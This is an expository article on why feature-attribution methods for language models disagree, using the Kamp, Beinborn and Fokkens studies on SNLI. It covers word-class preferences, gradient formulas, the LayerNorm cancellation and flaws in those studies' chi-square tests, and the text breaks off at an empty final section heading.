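# Word-class preferences and token-level agreement between feature-attribution methods

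## Feature attribution, disagreement between methods, and the parts of a phrase

Feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. When a language model assigns a label to a text, a feature-attribution method scores each token, the unit of text that the model reads, for its importance to that label. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods, and two of them, applied to the same text and model, often give their highest scores to different tokens. Some of these differences follow word class. In the phrase "the ships", one method may give its high score to the noun and another to "the". A token-by-token comparison counts this as a disagreement, although both high scores fall within the same phrase.

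*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) opens with an example of this kind. It applies six methods to a 13-token text about shipyard workers and ships, and marks the four tokens that each method scored highest. No two methods share the same four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens appear in at least one method's four. Six random draws of four tokens would cover about as many, between 11 and 12 on average. Yet most of the methods mark at least one token in the verb phrase "are standing" and at least one in "are unloading". Some also mark tokens in the same noun phrase, "shipyard workers" or "the ships", or different pieces of the word "unloading".

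From this, the three researchers hypothesize that methods agree more on phrases than on tokens. The example makes the idea plausible but is not enough to support it alone, because a random selection is more likely to include part of a phrase than a particular word. Four tokens drawn at random from 13 would include at least one token of a given two-token phrase 54% of the time.

### Tokens, scores and selections

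Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, but "unloading" becomes two tokens, "un" and "loading", so two methods can select the same word but different tokens within it. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of several hundred numbers that represents it. All later computation starts from these embeddings, and several attribution methods work directly on them.

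An attribution method returns one score for each token in the input, and this sequence of scores is the method's attribution profile. Researchers rarely compare the raw scores in two profiles, because the scores come in different units. Instead, they compare top-k selections, the k tokens with the highest scores (k = 4 in the shipyard example). Some methods give negative scores to tokens that count against the predicted label, so researchers must also choose whether to rank tokens by value or by magnitude. A strongly negative token is selected only if they rank by magnitude.

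Three of the six methods need an introduction here.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method generates many altered copies of the input, usually by masking some tokens if the input is text, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs and uses each token's coefficient as its score. Because the copies are a random sample, the scores are themselves uncertain, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates.

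SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The tokens are the players, and a token's score is its average effect on the output when it joins a set of other tokens. An input of 24 tokens has almost 17 million possible sets of tokens. Partition SHAP, the variant in the shipyard example, reduces the computation by arranging the tokens in a hierarchy of groups and dividing the credit first among groups, then within them.

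Integrated Gradients uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes when an embedding changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a row of padding tokens, to the real input and adds up the gradient along the way.

The other three methods also use gradients. Vanilla Gradient takes the gradient at the real input only. Gradient × Input combines that gradient with the token's embedding, and Integrated Gradient × Input does the same with the accumulated gradient.

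### Why researchers measure agreement

People use each of these profiles to explain the same prediction by the same model. If LIME ranks a verb highest and Gradient × Input ranks a full stop highest, a user who wants to know why the model answered "contradiction" has no obvious way to choose between them. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) point out in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that contradictory explanations cast doubt on the methods' usefulness in practice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of a model's training objective. This should reduce conflicts between explanations, but explanations that agree may still be wrong.

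The phrase "disagreement problem" comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which began with interviews of 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. For 21 of the 25, a different set of top features was enough to count as disagreement; many also cared about the order of those features and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Only one thought the raw scores were comparable. In a second group of 25 practitioners, 86% either resolved conflicts by ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve them.

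Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement on tables, images and text. Their text model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, trained to sort news by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words held the same rank in both lists. Agreement was higher when order was ignored. Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input shared 61% of their top words, where random selections would share about 25%. These two methods later turn out to differ most clearly in their choices within noun phrases, so how much they differ evidently varies with the model and task.

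Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared methods' rankings of all tokens using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They tested an LSTM-based model and DistilBERT, a compact transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. On DistilBERT, nearly all the correlations were weak. For sentence pairs from the SNLI corpus, LIME and Integrated Gradient had a correlation of 0.15, meaning they ordered about 58% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. The exceptions were closely related methods, such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, which builds on it, with a correlation of 0.56. On the LSTM-based model, some correlations were far higher. For single sentences from movie reviews, Integrated Gradient had a correlation of 0.87 with DeepLIFT and 0.97 with Grad-SHAP,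 a version of SHAP based on Integrated Gradient.

The same paper raises a serious objection to its own measure of agreement, the correlation between methods' full rankings of the tokens. In one movie-review sentence, most methods highlight roughly the same words, and "technically" stands out in almost all of them, yet the average correlation is 0.01. This can happen because the measure gives as much weight to the order of the unimportant tokens as to the order of the important ones. Neely and colleagues also question whether a single ideal ranking exists. When two words together create a contradiction, for example, it is unclear which is more important. They concluded that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations, which infer importance from a model's internal weights, by their agreement with attribution methods.

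Attribution methods still disagree in newer work. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) ran the same six methods as in the shipyard example on BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT, and found systematic differences between methods. ModernBERT was not reliably less biased than BERT. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) described methods as often agreeing only on coarse features of an input and differing, sometimes sharply, on the order of features.

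Their survey traces many of these conflicts to assumptions built into the methods. SHAP needs a rule for what counts as an absent token, LIME needs a definition of a nearby input, and Integrated Gradients needs a baseline and a path. Methods with different assumptions compute different quantities, and Sarpong and Commey think that asking which one is correct is usually ill-posed. For models that generate text, there are even more possible questions, since a score can concern the user's prompt or the words the model has already produced. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) concludes that no single standard can evaluate all of these uses.

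Disagreement between two methods is therefore weaker evidence that one of them is wrong. They can disagree because one fails or because they accurately measure different things. Either way, a user who reads both profiles simply as "importance" will misread at least one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, and plausible to the degree that it matches what people find convincing. These qualities are separate. Suppose a model has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the text contains the word "nobody", regardless of the other words. A profile that ranks "nobody" highest is then faithful, while one that ranks the clashing verbs highest is unfaithful, even though most readers would find it more plausible.

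Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because researchers can compare a top-k selection with the words that human annotators marked. Faithfulness has no such reference, so researchers often approximate it by removing the selected tokens and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. However, different approximations can rank the same explanations differently.

Kamp and colleagues (2024) cautiously suggest agreement between methods as a further proxy for faithfulness. They reason that a finding is more likely to be correct if several independent methods confirm it, so a method that disagrees with the majority is more likely to be unfaithful. But the methods are not always independent. Deep-SHAP and DeepLIFT agree partly because one contains the other, and Kamp and colleagues warn that some methods may correlate by design. The argument also doesn't fit comfortably with Sarpong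 and Commey's view that an outlier may just address a different question.

### The parts of a phrase

The noun phrase "a red shirt" contains three word classes, or parts of speech: "a" is a determiner, "red" an adjective and "shirt" a noun. The head of a phrase is the word that gives the phrase its type. Here the head is "shirt", which makes the whole a noun phrase and names the kind of thing it refers to. The other words are modifiers in the broad sense used here, which includes determiners. Some syntacticians instead treat the determiner as the head and call the whole a determiner phrase.

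Attribution methods don't account for the structure of the phrase. They score three tokens, and if one method selects only "shirt" from the phrase while another selects only "a", their overlap within it is zero. Whether that is a fair measure of their agreement depends on what a reader wants from the explanation. Either token may be enough for someone asking which part of the sentence mattered, but someone who suspects that the model reacts to the word "a" itself needs to know which of the two was selected.

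A more general complaint about using words as units is that meaning often spans several of them. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users group words into larger units before computing scores. Participants in the study found the resulting explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods, one of them Partition SHAP. This is evidence about what users like, but it leaves open whether larger units are more faithful.

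### The experiments behind the central results

The 2023 and 2024 studies by Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens use the same experimental set-up. The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one short text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The texts come from SNLI, which Stanford NLP's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* describes as 570,000 English sentence pairs written by people and labelled by hand. One premise in the Hugging Face copy of the dataset is "People on bicycles waiting at an intersection." It entails "There are people on bicycles." and contradicts "People on bicycles speed through an intersection." It is neutral towards "People are on mountain bikes." because it doesn't specify the type of bicycle.

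An extended version of the corpus, e-SNLI, adds human rationales, the words that annotators marked as important to the correct label. Each pair in the test data has rationales from at least three annotators, who marked four words on average, with a standard deviation of three, hence k = 4. A word's human score is the share of annotators who marked it. With three annotators, the score can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so ties are frequent. The 2023 study broke them at random.

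The researchers took DistilBERT, a network already trained on general text, and fine-tuned it on the 549,361 training pairs. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds and kept the model whose attribution profiles differed least from those of the other nine. It reaches an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. They then used ferret, a software package for comparing explanation methods, to compute all six attribution profiles for each test pair.

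The 2024 paper gives the number of test pairs as 9,842, which is the size of the development set. The 2023 paper gives 9,824, which matches the sum of the label counts in Dive into Deep Learning's *Natural Language Inference and the Dataset*. The error does not affect the results.

The studies use one model, one task and one language, so they cannot separate a method's general tendencies from its behaviour on this particular network. Keeping only the most typical of ten models also hides how much the profiles vary with the random seed. The comparison with humans is complicated because annotators explained the correct label, whereas the attribution methods explain the label that the model predicted. At an F1 score of 0.89 on balanced classes, those two labels differ for roughly one pair in nine.

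## How Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input score a token

Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input start with the same gradient and differ only in how they reduce its several hundred numbers to one score. Vanilla Gradient adds up the absolute values of the numbers. Gradient × Input multiplies each number by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, some of which are negative. Because of this difference, a token can rank near the top of one profile and near the bottom of the other.

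### From a gradient to one number

Let f be the model's score for one class, such as "contradiction", before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Let w be the embedding of one token, with d components (768 in DistilBERT). The gradient g of f with respect to w also has d components. Each component is the rate at which f changes when the matching component of w rises slightly and everything else stays fixed. If w changes by a small amount δ, f changes by about g·δ, the dot product g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

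The two scores are then:

- Vanilla Gradient = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|
- Gradient × Input = g·w = g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_dw_d

If a token has the embedding w = (2, 0, −1) and the gradient g = (2, −3, 1), Vanilla Gradient gives it a score of 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and Gradient × Input gives it 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. The output is most sensitive to the second component, which contributes half of the Vanilla Gradient score but nothing to the Gradient × Input score, because the embedding is zero there.

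Vanilla Gradient measures sensitivity. If every component of the embedding moved by a tiny amount h in whichever direction raises f, the output would rise by about 6h. Gradient × Input is closer to an estimate of contribution, since g·w approximates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The approximation is rough because a gradient describes small changes, and shrinking an embedding to zero is a large one. Gradient × Input can also give a low score to a token the model is very sensitive to, if the token's embedding is short or nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the embedding were reversed to (−2, 0, 1) and the gradient stayed the same, Gradient × Input would be −3 and Vanilla Gradient would still be 6.

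Researchers reduce a token's plain gradient to a single score in several ways, often under the same name. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists three from earlier papers: the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean length, and the mean of the signed components. The first two are never negative. The third can be zero for a token with a large gradient, as in the example, where 2 − 3 + 1 = 0.

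### What ferret computes

The two Kamp studies took their scores from ferret, which gets its gradients from Captum, a general library of attribution methods. For Vanilla Gradient, ferret calls Captum's Saliency routine, which by default returns the absolute value of each gradient component, and ferret adds these values up. For Gradient × Input, Captum returns the signed products of the gradient and embedding components, and ferret adds those up. These sums are the two formulas above.

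For Integrated Gradient, Captum averages the gradient over points between the baseline and the real input (50 by default). The baseline in ferret keeps the special tokens at the start and end of the input and puts padding tokens in between. If the user asks for the "× Input" version, Captum multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between input and baseline. Otherwise it returns the averaged gradient, and ferret adds up the components without first taking absolute values, so its plain Integrated Gradient score is signed, unlike its Vanilla Gradient score.

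In most papers, "Integrated Gradients" means the multiplied version, which is also Captum's default. Apart from numerical error, its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on the baseline. The plain version lacks this property, and its score is hard to interpret. The score is the average rate at which f would change if every component of the embedding rose by the same amount, and that direction has no obvious meaning for a word.

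This describes ferret's development version, whereas the Kamp studies used version 0.4.1. The documentation for that release lists the same two gradient routines, with the same switch for multiplying by the input, but omits how they reduce a gradient to one number. Results from Kamp and colleagues supply the missing evidence. They counted the peaks in each attribution profile that rise above the mean score, once using the mean of all scores and once using the mean of only the positive scores. Leaving out negative scores raises the mean, so fewer peaks exceed it. The average count fell from 7.30 to 3.47 for plain Integrated Gradient and from 6.83 to 3.51 for Gradient × Input. For Vanilla Gradient it was 4.58 both times, and the counts also matched at every other threshold they tried.

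Version 0.4.1 therefore gave signed scores for plain Integrated Gradient and unsigned scores for Vanilla Gradient. The counts can't show whether the Vanilla Gradient score was a sum of absolute values or a Euclidean length, since neither is ever negative. The distinction doesn't change how signs affect a selection.

### What a negative score does to a top-k selection

Kamp and colleagues rank tokens by signed value, not magnitude, so a token with a large negative score goes to the bottom of the list even if the model is very sensitive to it.

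A short example shows how much this can matter. In *ferret* (2022), Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues explain how a sentiment classifier rates the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!". The classifier misses the irony and gives the sentence a 92% probability of being positive. These are the scores of the four gradient methods for the class "positive":

| Token | Vanilla Gradient | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradient | Integrated Gradient × Input |
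|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

With k = 4, Vanilla Gradient selects "nap", "movie" and both occurrences of "great". Gradient × Input selects "nap", "a", the second "great" and the exclamation mark. The noun "movie" has the second-largest gradient but ranks sixth of seven under Gradient × Input because its score is negative. Gradient × Input selects the determiner "a" even though it has the smallest gradient.

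The two methods share two of their four tokens. If Gradient × Input ranked by magnitude, it would select "nap", "movie", "for" and the first "Great", and the overlap would rise to three. So part of the disagreement in this sentence comes from the sign. Ranking by both g·w and |g·w| would isolate this effect on any dataset without computing new gradients.

Gradient × Input gives only three tokens a positive score, so the exclamation mark, the least negative of the rest, ranks fourth and counts among the "most important" tokens even though it counts against the class. Integrated Gradient × Input gives all seven tokens negative scores, so its top four are the tokens with the smallest magnitudes, and "nap", which has the largest, ranks last.

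There is still a good argument for ranking by value. Someone who asks why the model chose a label wants the words that supported it, not those that opposed it. Attanasio and colleagues apply the same logic in ferret's evaluation measures, which discard tokens with negative scores before testing how much the remaining ones matter. Vanilla Gradient can't make this distinction because it scores a word equally high whether the word supports or opposes the label.

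The argument depends on the sign being right, but there is reason to doubt the sign in this sentence. Attanasio and colleagues also deleted each token in turn and recorded the change in the prediction. These leave-one-out scores have a correlation of −0.81 with Gradient × Input, so the two methods rank 19 of the 21 token pairs in opposite order. Flipping the sign of every Gradient × Input score would have given a ranking that agreed with the leave-one-out scores better than any of the six methods did. One seven-token sentence can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a negative Gradient × Input score doesn't always mean that the token lowers the output.

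Bastings and colleagues give a similar example from a BERT model that classifies movie reviews. The token "eastwood" scores highest in the sentence by the Euclidean length of the gradient and lowest by Gradient × Input. They point out that a developer who suspects the model reacts to names would not know whether this example supports the suspicion.

### LayerNorm and the vanishing sum

Gradient × Input has a further problem in transformers, which comes from a step called LayerNorm. It shifts and rescales a vector so that its components have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If x is a token's vector, m the mean of its components and v their variance, the output is

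y = (x − m) / √(v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A learned rescaling and shift usually follow, but they don't affect the argument.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, tested Gradient × Input against a requirement called conservation: the scores of all inputs should add up to the model's output, so that each input receives a share of it. This can be checked one layer at a time by comparing the total of gradient times value for the numbers that enter a layer with the total for those that leave it. Their Proposition 3.2 gives the relation for LayerNorm:

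total before = (1 − v / (v + ε)) × total after

If v is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the factor in brackets is about 0.00001, so the total almost disappears. Their Proposition 3.1 shows that the total also generally changes in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that mix information between tokens. This happens because each head averages the tokens using weights computed from those same tokens. The loss in LayerNorm is more severe.

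The collapse occurs because making x one percent longer increases both x − m and the square root of the variance by one percent. Their ratio stays the same, so nothing later in the network changes. The output's slope in the direction of x, which g·x measures, is therefore zero apart from the effect of ε.

The following claim about BERT-type models is derived from this result; Ali and colleagues did not publish it. They write LayerNorm with a mean and variance taken across tokens, whereas BERT takes them across the components of a single token. The same algebra then gives a stronger conclusion, that g·x is close to zero for each token separately, not just in total. This holds wherever x reaches the rest of the network only through LayerNorm.

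BERT's input layer meets that condition. It adds a position embedding p, which encodes the token's place in the text, to the word embedding w and applies LayerNorm to the sum x = w + p. (BERT also adds an embedding for the text segment, which DistilBERT leaves out.) A small change in w changes x by the same amount, so both have the same gradient g. Then

g·w + g·p = g·x ≈ 0, and so g·w ≈ −g·p.

The example from the start of the section fits this pattern if p = (0, 1, 0). Adding the word and position embeddings gives x = (2, 1, −1), and g·x = 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. Gradient × Input gives the word a score of 3, which the position term of −3 cancels. The Vanilla Gradient score, the sum of the absolute values of g, is still 6 because it does not depend on the direction of the embedding.

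In this situation, Gradient × Input measures how the output responds when the mixture shifts from position towards word, so a score of 3 no longer measures the word's contribution to the output. This is because only the direction of the centred vector matters after LayerNorm, so lengthening the word embedding has the same effect as shortening the position embedding. A model that encodes position in another way, for instance by rotating vectors inside the attention heads, does not add p. If such a model applies LayerNorm directly to the word embeddings, g·w is close to zero for every token, and the ranking depends on the small remainder left by ε and rounding.

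LayerNorm affects ferret's plain Integrated Gradient more severely. Adding the same number to every component of x raises the mean m by that number, so x − m doesn't change. The slope in that direction, which is the sum of the components of g, is therefore zero for any ε. In the example, 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. The same is true at each point on the path from baseline to input, so the components of the averaged gradient also sum to zero. A method that adds up these signed components would return only rounding error for every token. A user might not notice, because ferret by default rescales each profile to a standard size, which makes rounding errors look like ordinary scores.

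Two results from Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted cues fit this account. On BERT, the mean of the signed components found fewer than half of the cues, while absolute values found at least 87% in every test. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also had identical precision in all nine tests on BERT, but not on an LSTM. If the scaled embeddings were LayerNorm's complete input, the gradients along the path would differ only in length, so both methods would rank the tokens in the same order.

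### Does this apply to the Kamp studies?

The derivation requires the gradient with respect to w, before the model adds p and applies LayerNorm. ferret's code looks up the embeddings, passes them directly to the model, and differentiates with respect to them. This meets the requirement because the usual implementation of BERT adds position embeddings and applies LayerNorm after receiving them.

It is less certain whether the cancellation between word and position occurs in DistilBERT, the model in the Kamp studies. Older releases of its code appear to have passed ready-made embeddings straight to the first attention layer, skipping the position embeddings and the first LayerNorm. If the studies ran on such a release, the cancellation doesn't arise, but all four gradient methods would have explained a network that received no information about word order, while LIME and Partition SHAP, which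 alter the text and run the complete model, explained the real one. If they ran on a later release, the cancellation applies, and the scores of plain Integrated Gradient were rounding error. How to interpret the low agreement of the gradient methods with the others therefore depends a good deal on the version of the model code. Rerunning a few inputs and printing the sums before ferret rescales them would show which case applies.

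The algebra does not predict which word classes a method will favour in either case. The term −g·p contains no word embedding, but g depends on every word in the input, so a noun and a determiner at the same position can still receive different scores. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Kamp and colleagues connect LayerNorm with word class. LayerNorm is one possible source of the differences measured between methods, and testing this would require comparing the selections with and without the cancellation.

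### Treating parts of the network as constant

Ali and colleagues also propose a fix that would make such a test possible. When computing the explanation, they treat the attention weights and the factor 1/√(v + ε) in LayerNorm as constants. The model's prediction stays the same, but the gradient no longer passes through these quantities. LayerNorm becomes a linear operation that only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant, and the total is the same before and after it. In code, this takes a few calls to detach these values from the gradient calculation, followed by ordinary Gradient × Input.

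The repair can change a score greatly. In the three-component example, the ordinary gradient (2, −3, 1) is perpendicular to the centred input, which is proportional to (4, 1, −5). Holding the LayerNorm factor constant restores the component in that direction, so the gradient becomes (2, −3, 1) + c(4, 1, −5), where c depends on the later layers. If c = 1, the word's score rises from 3 to 16 and the position's from −3 to −2. If c = −1, the word's score falls to −10. The components of the repaired gradient still sum to zero because LayerNorm still subtracts the mean, so a method that adds them up still gives every token a score of zero.

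To compare explanations, Ali and colleagues started with a text of only unknown-word tokens and restored the original tokens from most to least relevant. They measured how quickly the model's confidence in the correct class rose, as the area under a curve. On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, random order scored 0.664 and ordinary Gradient × Input scored 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant raised this to 0.855, holding only the LayerNorm factor constant raised it to 0.907, and holding both constant raised it to 0.908. On all nine datasets, which included images and molecules, the LayerNorm change improved the result more than the attention change, which on its own made the result slightly worse on two datasets.

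These tests support the repair, but they also weaken the case against the original method. Ordinary Gradient × Input did far better than random order on SST-2 and beat every method based on attention weights alone, so its rankings are clearly informative. One can also reject the conservation requirement. The model is insensitive to the length of x, so a zero slope in that direction is accurate. The mistake is to read the result as a division of the output among the tokens.

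*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the attention half of the repair with AttnLRP, a 2024 method that sends part of each score back through the attention weights instead of treating them as fixed. Both belong to the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) family, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer. The benchmark was leave-one-out, which masks each token in turn and records the change in the output. For BERT on SST, the attention half of the repair had an average correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets.

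You et al. think the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights, is a major source of the error. When several raw scores are large and similar, the weights are nearly equal and the local slope is a poor measure of any one token's effect, even though removing that token could change the output considerably. Fixing the weights avoids this problem, and it helped most in the middle and later layers. In a test that deletes tokens in order of their scores, fixing the weights did better than AttnLRP on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36) but slightly worse on SST (0.79 against 0.83).

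They also found that propagation rules can give different explanations for the same function. The product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24 whichever pair one multiplies first. But AttnLRP splits a score equally between two factors, so it gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network starts with 2 × 3, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with 3 × 4. Gradient × Input gives each number 24 in both cases, because a gradient depends only on the function. Repairs to parts of a network don't guarantee this consistency, since the scores can depend on how a programmer has divided the calculation into steps.

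You et al. did not vary the treatment of LayerNorm, so their results are evidence about the attention weights but do not show how much the cancellation between word and position distorts a ranking.

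## Which word classes each method selects

Researchers can't predict from a method's formula which word classes it will favour, so they have to count. Kamp and colleagues did this for all six methods on the SNLI test pairs. They recorded what share of the four highest-scoring tokens in each profile were stop words and what share were punctuation. Stop words are very common words, such as "the", "is" and "on", that software often filters out of a text. The researchers also compared the five parts of speech that human annotators chose most often: nouns, verbs, adjectives, adpositions (in English, mostly prepositions) and determiners.

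### Stop words and punctuation

The percentages below are calculated backwards from the chi-square statistics that Kamp and colleagues published. Treating whole percentages as counts out of 100 tokens reproduces all 42 of their statistics for stop words and punctuation. The last column assumes that the stop-word list contains no punctuation marks.

| Selected by | Stop words | Punctuation | Other tokens |
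|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 14% | 1% | 85% |
| Human annotators | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| LIME | 20% | 4% | 76% |
| Partition SHAP | 21% | 3% | 76% |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 34% | 10% | 56% |
| Integrated Gradient | 38% | 9% | 53% |
| Gradient × Input | 40% | 11% | 49% |

On average, two of the four tokens that Gradient × Input selects are stop words or punctuation marks, compared with 0.6 for Vanilla Gradient.

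The same calculation can't identify which part of speech is which, because swapping two classes' labels doesn't change a chi-square statistic. However, Kamp and colleagues report that Vanilla Gradient selects the most nouns and Gradient × Input the fewest. The statistic between LIME and Partition SHAP is exactly zero, so their rounded shares are evidently the same, and those of human annotators are very close to both.

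Kamp and colleagues divide the methods into two groups. One contains Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradient and Integrated Gradient × Input. The other contains Vanilla Gradient, LIME, Partition SHAP and the human annotators. The stop-word shares in the table support this division, with a gap of 13 percentage points between Partition SHAP and Integrated Gradient × Input and differences of at most seven points within each group.

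Negative scores alone can't explain why some methods select many stop words and others don't. The three methods that select many are all gradient methods that produce negative scores, and Vanilla Gradient never produces them. But LIME and Partition SHAP also produce negative scores, and leaving those out of the mean lowered their average peak counts as well, from 5.34 to 3.56 for LIME and from 4.54 to 3.34 for Partition SHAP. The sign may still contribute if some methods get it wrong more often than others.

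### How much punctuation would a random selection contain?

The three signed gradient methods select about as much punctuation as a random selection would. Punctuation makes up about 10% of the tokens they select, which Kamp and colleagues treat as a preference. However, an SNLI pair normally contains two full stops, and the average input has 21 tokens according to the 2023 study and 24.4 according to the 2024 study, so full stops alone make up 8–10% of the input.

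Something similar may be true of stop words. The premise "People on bicycles waiting at an intersection." has three hypotheses in the dataset, and 36–43% of the tokens in the resulting pairs are stop words. Gradient × Input and the two Integrated Gradient variants select 34–40% stop words. Three pairs with the same premise are only an illustration. The 2024 paper doesn't report a count over the whole test set, though one would be easy to make.

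If the test set resembles these pairs, then, contrary to the usual description, the signed gradient methods would have little preference for or against stop words and punctuation, while Vanilla Gradient, LIME, Partition SHAP and the annotators would select far fewer of both than chance predicts. That would not prove that the signed gradient methods choose at random. They could follow some pattern unrelated to these two classes, and Gradient × Input may still select fewer nouns than a random draw would.

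Plain Integrated Gradient may select tokens almost at random. If the Kamp studies used a later release of the DistilBERT code, LayerNorm reduces this method's scores to rounding error, and the tokens selected would probably fall into word classes roughly in proportion to each class's frequency. The table is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because Gradient × Input has almost the same shares and its scores don't vanish in the same way.

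The human figure of 1% for punctuation does not measure whether people consider punctuation important. The annotations contain no label for punctuation, so Kamp and colleagues (2023) gave every punctuation mark a human score of zero. The 1% presumably comes from inputs where the annotators marked fewer than four words between them and random tie-breaking filled the remaining places. The match with Vanilla Gradient's 1% is therefore no evidence that this method resembles human judgement.

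### The chi-square tests

A chi-square test compares the counts for two methods with the counts expected if both had the same underlying shares. A larger gap between the observed and expected counts gives a larger statistic and a smaller p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the underlying shares were equal.

Kamp and colleagues tested each pair separately for stop words, punctuation and parts of speech. One group has three methods and the other has four members, so there were 12 pairs across the groups and 36 tests. Of these tests, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, compared with none of the 27 tests within the groups.

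Of the 11 exceptions across the groups, six involve Integrated Gradient × Input, which Kamp and colleagues place roughly between the groups. It doesn't differ significantly from Partition SHAP on any of the three measures. Six of the 11 concern punctuation, where low frequencies make differences harder to detect. Vanilla Gradient differs significantly from all three signed gradient methods on every measure.

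Running 36 tests at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about two significant results even if no real differences existed. The Bonferroni correction, which is strict, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to 0.0014. Four results remain significant after the correction, with Vanilla Gradient differing from both Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient on stop words and on parts of speech. The differences between the signed gradient methods and LIME, Partition SHAP or the annotators are no longer significant.

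That would be a serious weakness if the tests had used the right sample size, but they almost certainly didn't. Counts out of 100 reproduce the statistics exactly, which implies that Kamp and colleagues entered percentages as if they were token counts. Each method actually selected about 39,000 tokens, four from each of the 9,824 test pairs.

Stop words make up 14% of the tokens Vanilla Gradient selects and 20% of those LIME selects. With 100 tokens from each method, this difference gives a test statistic of 0.9 and a p-value of 0.35, which is not statistically significant. With 39,000 tokens each, the statistic is roughly 500, and even a difference of one percentage point would be significant.

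However, using the full token counts would overstate the certainty, because the test assumes independent observations. Four tokens from one input aren't independent, and every method scored the same inputs. A better approach would be to resample whole inputs many times and report how much the difference in shares varies. The result would probably still contradict the claim that the members of a group are alike, because the gap between Vanilla Gradient and LIME would be about 11 times its standard error even if each input counted as a single observation.

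The test found no significant differences within groups because it assumed a small sample. The percentages still fall into two groups, but the members of a group are not interchangeable. Vanilla Gradient in particular selects fewer stop words than the annotators do, and the parts of speech it selects differ more from theirs than those selected by LIME or Partition SHAP.

### Full stops as a sign of a nearby word

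Nearly every SNLI sentence ends in a full stop, so its presence doesn't indicate which label is correct. Kamp and colleagues therefore think it very unlikely that the model uses punctuation as a shortcut, and they attribute the selected full stops to the methods. They suggest that some methods find the approximate position of an important word but miss the exact token. In "There are people on bicycles.", the full stop would then score highly because it is next to "bicycles".

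This is possible, but chance could also explain the numbers, because a random selection would include about as many full stops. The argument also holds only if a token that is always present can't affect the model's output. But a transformer mixes information between tokens at every layer, so the vector at the full stop can hold information about the rest of the sentence, which later layers can use. The model would then depend on the full stop even though the mark itself carries no information about the label.

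*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) gives some evidence of this kind of dependence in text-generating models. It found that punctuation formed the largest group among the most influential prompt tokens. Both ordinary prompts and prompts optimized by an algorithm depended on punctuation and nouns. A classifier trained on SNLI may behave differently, but high scores for punctuation are not necessarily errors of the method.

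Researchers could test the near-miss explanation with the existing profiles. If a method selects a full stop in place of the word before it, it should do so more often when that word is important, for instance when LIME or the annotators select it. If the selections are random, the word's importance should make no difference. Kamp and colleagues call for more research to separate the two kinds of information, and the 2025 study by Kamp, Bakker and Blok does this with artificial texts and random labels. Kamp's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models* (2026), attributes conflicts between methods to systematic deviations of both models and methods. This is a more cautious position than that of the 2024 paper, which attributes the punctuation preference to the method.

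### Other tasks and models

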